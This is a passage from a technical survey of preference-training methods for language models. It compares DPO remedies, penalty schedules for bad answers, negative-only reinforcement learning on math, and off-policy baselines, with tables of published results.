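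The results for Pythia-2.8B fit the theory better. MMLU-Pro is uninformative for this model because every version scored close to chance, but ARC scores were well above the 25 expected from guessing. Calibration raised ARC scores by 3.1 points for DPO, 4.1 for IPO and 4.4 for SimPO, the losses whose ratio often fell below the band. It raised them by only 1.2 for CPO and 0.8 for DIL-BCE, and lowered them by 1.6 for DDRO. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the pattern across losses is stronger evidence than any single change.

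When a judge model compared open-ended answers from Pythia-2.8B, calibrated DPO won 70.6% of length-corrected comparisons with the baseline, and calibrated DIL-BCE won 51.4%. This is the clearest sign that calibration improves a model that hasn't collapsed. However, the learning rate for Pythia-2.8B was more than 300 times the rate for Mistral-7B, and a lower rate might have produced part of the gain without calibration.

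### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how each remedy would affect a pair whose chosen response has fallen by 4 and whose rejected response has fallen by 14. It assumes β = 0.1, 100 tokens per response and, for GAW-PO, that all rejected tokens have the average weight. The target ratio for reward calibration is 2, as in the example pair.

| Remedy | Ratio at the start | Chosen weight after the fall | Rejected weight after the fall | Ratio after the fall |
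|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 1.00 |
| NLL term, λ = 0.2, averaged | 1.04 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 1.07 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 1.00 | 0.439 | 0.073 | 6.00 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 1.33 |
| GAW-PO | 2.04 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 2.04 |
| AdaDPO | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 1.11 |
| DPO with reward calibration | 2.00 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 2.00 |

A developer should first lower the learning rate, since that needs no change to the loss. If the chosen responses are reliably good, the easiest change to the loss is to add an NLL term. DPOP suits responses that should stay about as likely as before but aren't worth copying more closely. If the chosen response's likelihood starts falling immediately, DPO-Shift or calibration can act from the first step, unlike DPOP and AdaDPO.

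The last table compares the remedies for text models. "Almost none" means that the remedy reuses log probabilities that DPO already computes.

| Remedy | Added settings | Extra cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL term | λ, and whether to average over tokens | Almost none | 73.1% on GSM8K against 61.8% without it, using the model's own correct solutions |
| DPOP | λ | Almost none | Better results than DPO on several datasets, including near-identical pairs |
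| C2-DPO | Type and strength of constraint | Almost none | Its derivation, and reported gains over DPO on several models |
| DPO-Shift | f | Almost none | An average of 45.7 at β = 0.002, where plain DPO collapsed |
| Gated penalty | Where the gate closes, and how far | Almost none | The first-order calculation |
| SLIME | Eight numbers | None; it needs no reference model | Better results than untuned DPO and SimPO on three small models |
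| GAW-PO | Adapter size for measuring gradients | 63 GPU-hours for 209,000 pairs | 47.8 against 45.7 for a uniform weight, three runs each |
| AdaDPO | Cap on the ratio | Almost none | Higher length-corrected scores than DPO in 13 of 16 settings |
| Reward calibration | Smoothing rate | 3% to 18% more training time | 70.6% of comparisons won by calibrated DPO on Pythia-2.8B |

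## Deciding how strongly to penalize bad answers

Most fixes for DPO either weaken the penalty on bad answers or outweigh it. Taken to the extreme, they reduce to supervised fine-tuning on the good answers. Models usually learn more with some penalty than with none, but the best strength for it depends on where the answers come from and how far training has progressed.

### What the penalty adds

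In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues separated two parts of preference training: sampling answers from the model being trained, and lowering the probability of bad answers (the negative gradient). They expected both to matter most when the reference model rarely writes the best answers.

To test this, they built tasks with known rewards. One rewarded the shortest possible answers, which the reference model seldom wrote, and DPO shortened the model's answers much more than SFT on the chosen responses from the same pairs. Another rewarded answers of about average length, which the reference model already wrote often, and the two methods did about equally well. On real preference data, DPO raised the scores a reward model gave the answers more than SFT did, both for Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm and for Mistral 7B on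 UltraFeedback.

DPO differs from SFT in more than its penalty on bad answers, so a smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence of the penalty's effect. In it, a model wrote ten-token answers from a vocabulary of 100 tokens and trained on the best of several samples. Adding an explicit penalty on bad answers improved the result substantially, enough to match IPO.

Separately, when the best answers were rare, DPO on newly sampled pairs, ranked by a reward model, learned faster and performed better in the end than DPO on fixed pairs. It also beat reinforcement learning in these tasks.

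Tajwar and colleagues also prove that a penalty can make the chosen response more likely than SFT alone would. But the proof requires the average inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients to be zero or negative. This average is usually positive in fine-tuning, so the proof does not apply to most fine-tuning.

### Endpoint probing

These comparisons show whether a penalty helped by the end of training, but not what it did along the way. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, used a method called endpoint probing to find out. The method works backward from a finished training run:

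1. Give the final model a set of held-out prompts and save its answers, the endpoints.
2. Return to an earlier checkpoint and compute the gradient of the endpoints' log probability.
3. Compute the update from the good answers and the update from the bad answers separately.
4. Take the inner product of each update with the endpoint gradient.

For a DPO pair, the good half of the loss scores d_w g_w·g_e and the bad half scores −d_l g_l·g_e, where g_e is the endpoint gradient. These add up to the score of the full update. A positive score for either half means that it moves the model toward its own final answers.

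Suppose both weights are 1, the chosen gradient is (1, 0) and the rejected one is (1.2, 1.6), as in the earlier example. If the endpoint gradient is (1, −0.5), the good half scores 1 and the bad half −0.4, so the penalty moves the model away from its final answer. If the endpoint gradient is (1, −1), the bad half scores +0.4 and the penalty helps.

In tests with DPO and PPO, the scores matched the actual effect of one small gradient step almost perfectly. They don't show whether the final answers are good. AdamW's steps can also differ from the raw gradient.

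Wang and colleagues studied four methods. NPO trains only on bad answers. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are reinforcement learning methods that score newly sampled answers, then make those that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely.

| Method and prompts | Good half | Bad half | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, forgetting task | None | Toward endpoints | Toward |
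| DPO, prompts like the training data | Toward | No clear effect | Toward |
| DPO, new kinds of prompt, early | Toward | Away | Toward |
| DPO, new kinds of prompt, late | Away | Toward | Toward |
| PPO, new kinds of prompt | Toward | Away | Near zero, slightly away |
| GRPO, tool use and math | Toward | Away | Near zero on tool use, toward on math |

NPO's result is unsurprising, because the penalty is the only part of the loss that changes the model. The reversal in DPO is more informative. It appeared in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B when they were trained on UltraFeedback and given helpfulness prompts from Anthropic-HH. In Qwen, it occurred between steps 120 and 150, and sampling the endpoints at random instead of taking the most likely tokens did not change it.

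The reversal also appeared when Qwen trained with DPO on newly sampled pairs, though in only one run. Fresh samples therefore don't explain why PPO behaves differently from DPO. The loss and the source of the reward may matter more.

### Shifting weight from good to bad answers

Half of the DPO loss can be useful even while it moves the model away from its final answers. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the half that penalizes bad answers during early training, when it had this effect. In a separate test, they continued training from a late checkpoint without the half that rewards good answers, which by then was moving the model away from its final answers. Both changes lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval. They conclude that each half restrains the other at the stage when it isn't driving the model toward its final answers.

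Controlled DPO is a schedule that multiplies DPO's chosen weight by 2(1 − λ) and its rejected weight by 2λ, where λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. For Qwen3-1.7B, changing λ between steps 100 and 200 worked best on validation data.

| Step | λ | Chosen weight, relative to DPO | Rejected weight, relative to DPO | Ratio d_w/d_l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | No penalty |
| 125 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
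| 150 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 175 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| From 200 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The example pair's disentanglement band runs from 1.2 to 3.33, and this schedule is inside it for only about 22 steps. Any benefit the schedule has therefore doesn't come from keeping every pair inside the band.

Excluding the one selected on validation data, the alternative schedules won 83.6% to 87.9% of comparisons with the SFT model on Qwen3-1.7B, while standard DPO won 72.1%. On Llama3-8B, they won 69.5% to 77.5%, while DPO won 67.1%. These win rates are not corrected for answer length, so longer answers could account for some of the gain over DPO.

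The schedule also seems to contradict the ablations. It removes the bad half early and the good half late, the same two changes that lowered win rates. One possible explanation is that the early phase does little good by itself but prepares the model for the penalty. Ren and Sutherland found a similar benefit from extra fine-tuning before DPO, although their fine-tuning included the rejected responses. Running the early phase followed by ordinary DPO, and ordinary DPO followed by the late phase, would help settle this.

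The late phase can run without a chosen response because the schedule keeps DPO's fading weight, which limits the penalty much as NPO's does.

### How PPO and GRPO responded to a changed penalty

For PPO and GRPO, Wang and colleagues changed only the strength of the penalty on bad answers. They tried weakening it periodically, keeping it constant, and, for GRPO, strengthening it as the number of prompts the model solved on every attempt increased. The table gives the settings they selected and the implied average strength.

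| Method and model | Task | Selected rule | Average penalty, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Pythia-2.8B | Conversation | Cut by up to 8%, periodically | 0.98 |
| PPO, Qwen3-1.7B | Conversation | Cut by up to 1%, periodically | About 0.995 |
| PPO, Llama3-8B | Conversation | Cut by up to 99%, periodically | 0.69 |
| GRPO, Gemma4-E4B | Function calling | Cut by up to 0.1%, periodically | 0.9996 |
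| GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B | Simulated retail service | Strengthened with success | Between 1 and 1.8 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B | Math | Constant | 0.9 |

The changed versions scored higher in all six settings, with three runs each. But a penalty that never falls below 99.9% of its usual strength is almost the same as no change, so the gain on function calling probably reflects variation between runs or the choice of settings and checkpoints. The selected rules also differ in direction. These results support tuning the penalty for a particular model, but not a general rule for PPO or GRPO.

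### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a program can check the final answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The simplest method, REINFORCE, multiplies the gradient of each answer's log probability by a reward of +1 if the answer is right or −1 if it is wrong.

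GRPO instead subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a share p of the answers is right, each right answer gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). With one right answer out of eight, the weights are 2.65 and −0.38, and with seven right, they are 0.38 and −2.65. The positive and negative weights always sum to zero, so GRPO corrects for unequal numbers of right and wrong answers much as KTO's imbalance rule does. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, GRPO makes no update.

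Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight answers per problem. One version learned only from right answers and another only from wrong ones. A third, Weighted-REINFORCE, learned from both, with a reward of 0.1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones.

They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it, they sampled n = 256 answers per problem, counted the c right ones and computed

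Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With four answers, one of them right, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Each cell in the table gives Pass@1 followed by Pass@256.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
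| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Training on wrong answers alone gave most of the usual gain at one attempt and lost nothing at 256 attempts. Training on right answers alone also helped at one attempt, but on MATH the model did worse than the untrained one from four attempts onward. The MATH results are the most reliable. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between scores of 53.3 and 56.7 is one problem.

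The cause appears to be a loss of diversity. Entropy on held-out problems dropped quickly when the model was trained only on right answers, but stayed close to its original level when it was trained only on wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues explain this with the softmax function. Raising the probability of a sampled right answer lowers the probability of every alternative, including other right answers, whereas lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities. The squeezing effect is less of a danger here because the answers are on-policy.

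### Why the weights matter less on fresh samples

These results are puzzling because, with plain REINFORCE on exact samples from the current model, right-only and wrong-only training have the same average gradient. Right-only training gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, while wrong-only training gives them 0 and −1, so the two rewards differ by 1 for every answer. This constant difference has no average effect, because the upward push on an answer when the model samples it cancels the downward push when the model samples others. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) states the general result that subtracting a baseline from on-policy rewards reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

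By the same argument, a reward of 0.1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones gives an average gradient in the same direction as +1 and −1, but 55% as large. The differences between the trained models must therefore come from something else, such as the limited number of samples, several updates on one batch, clipping, or averaging over tokens.

Limited sampling alone could reduce diversity. Suppose a model splits its probability equally between two correct solutions. Training only on correct answers raises the probability of whichever solution is sampled first, and one step of size 1 on the logits moves the split from 50–50 to 73–27. Later samples might reverse this, but over many steps chance can leave one solution dominant. Training only on wrong answers makes no update here, because the model never produces one.

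The argument also makes the probing results for GRPO harder to explain. If rewards are simply right or wrong, both halves should on average move the model in the same direction, but the probe found that they moved it in opposing directions. On MATH, Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and discarded unlikely tokens, so the answers were not exact draws from the model. Raising the probability of any such answer concentrates the model more on its most likely text, and lowering it does the reverse. This could explain the opposing directions on MATH, but less easily on the retail task, where they sampled at a temperature of 1.

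### How far the result for wrong answers extends

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode off. Wrong-only training raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, almost the 94.5 that the same model reached with thinking on. Right-only training gave no improvement. Penalizing the model's usual mistakes was enough to bring out an ability it already had. A model that rarely finds a right answer has less ability to bring out this way.

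Both models came from the Qwen family, which is known for strong mathematical ability before this kind of training. Training only on wrong answers also gave noticeably worse results after hundreds of gradient steps, while Weighted-REINFORCE did not. A small reward for right answers is therefore a sensible safeguard in a long training run, even when the goal is diversity.

### When wrong answers are nearly right

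In GRPO, as in DPO, penalizing the correct steps in a wrong answer can cause right answers to gain little probability, or even lose some. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this effect in GRPO lazy likelihood displacement.

For each problem, they restored the original model, made one GRPO update on that problem, and recorded the average change in the log probability of the right answers. Many right answers barely gained probability, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a significant share lost it. Without the penalty on wrong answers, most gained far more. But for some problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, right answers gained less without the penalty, so it can also help them.

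The smallest gains came when the wrong answers were nearly right or had only a formatting error. In one problem, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. One wrong solution listed the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized every token of that solution equally, including the correct list of primes.

Their correction, NTHR, scores each token of a wrong answer by how closely its hidden embedding matches those of the right answers, weighted by how similar the model's prediction errors are. It resembles the CHES score but works on single tokens. If a token scores above a threshold set by the right answers' influence on one another, NTHR reduces its penalty. In the solution about primes, high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". In the one-update test, removing the penalty from such tokens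 consistently increased the right answers' gains, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

The effect on test scores is less certain. Deng and colleagues gave five math tests equal weight in their average, although AIME24 and AMC have only 30 and 40 problems. The last column averages the gains on the other three tests, which have many more problems.

| Model and training data | GRPO, five tests | NTHR, five tests | NTHR's gain on the three larger tests |
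|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.7 | 12.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 27.0 | 28.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.1 | 41.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 37.8 | 39.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.9 | 36.3 | −1.2 |

The 3B model's whole improvement came from solving one more AIME problem and five more AMC problems. So there is good evidence that NTHR protects the probability of right answers, but weak evidence that this makes the model better at math. Removing the penalty altogether lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average across five tests from 41.1 to 39.8.

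*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which models learned substantially more from near misses, or nearly right answers, than from random wrong answers. The two findings are compatible, because a near miss shows exactly where a solution fails but also contains the most correct text that a uniform penalty can damage. This is a reason to keep near misses and spare their correct steps from the penalty.

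### Answers from an older or different model

Reinforcement learning often trains on answers that an earlier version of the model wrote, because waiting for fresh samples leaves hardware idle. The baseline then changes the direction of training as well as its noise. Arnal and colleagues use this in asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), which lowers the baseline by a constant δ. With rewards of 1 and 0, the weights become

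1 − p + δ for a right answer and −(p − δ) for a wrong one.

If half the answers are right and δ is 0.1, right answers get a weight of 0.6 and wrong ones −0.4. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* justifies the smaller penalty on the grounds that another model's failures are not particularly worth learning from. The current model may never make those mistakes, and lowering their probability further can only disturb it.

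Lowering the baseline adds δ to the weight of every answer, right or wrong, which amounts to adding SFT on the older model's output. On hard problems, this can make wrong answers more likely. If only 5% of answers are right and δ is 0.1, a wrong answer gets a weight of +0.05. It also helps to check the sign in the code, because *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) defines the offset with the opposite sign, so a positive δ strengthens the penalty.

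*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that no baseline completely solves the problem of instability. Guaranteeing stability generally requires lowering the baseline until the worst answers have a reward of zero, which removes the penalty and what the model could learn from it. The alternative is to scale the penalty, up to a limit, by the importance ratio, which is an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The loss then strongly penalizes only mistakes the current model still makes.

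Experiments support a weaker penalty on old answers, but the gains from a simple offset are modest. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found that AsymRE with an offset of δ = 0.1 worked on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, including when the training answers arrived with a delay. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that a similar offset raised average Pass@1 from 46.4 to 48.5, though not on every benchmark. In the same paper, MinPRO, which uses importance ratios for the text leading up to each token, reached 59.4. If this result holds more widely, accounting for how far each answer is from the current model matters more than choosing a single penalty for all answers.

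### Choosing a strength

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing fresh answers with old ones, and accuracy at one attempt with accuracy at many.

| Situation | Penalty that did best | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference pairs | None at first, then stronger than DPO's | Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B, conversation |
| Fresh math answers, many attempts | Stronger, with right answers weighted at 0.1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
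| Fresh math answers, one attempt | Little difference between equal and stronger | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Fresh math answers, many near misses | Standard, but weaker on shared tokens | Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters; small gains |
| Fresh tool-use conversations | Stronger as success rises | Qwen3.5-9B, simulated retail service |
| Answers from an older model | Weaker | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K |

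Equal rewards of +1 and −1, or standard GRPO, are a reasonable start when the samples are fresh and the checker is reliable. If users will sample many answers and keep the best, or if entropy is falling quickly, reducing the weight on right answers is worth trying. The learning rate may then need retuning, because changing one reward also changes the size of the average gradient.

When samples are old, the first step is to refresh them more often, and the second is to limit the penalty on answers the current model would almost never write. Preference pairs from other models raise the same problem, which helps explain why so many fixes to DPO weaken the penalty on rejected answers. For such pairs, the schedule that shifts weight from good answers to bad ones is promising, but it should be tested using length-corrected win rates before it replaces a constant weight.
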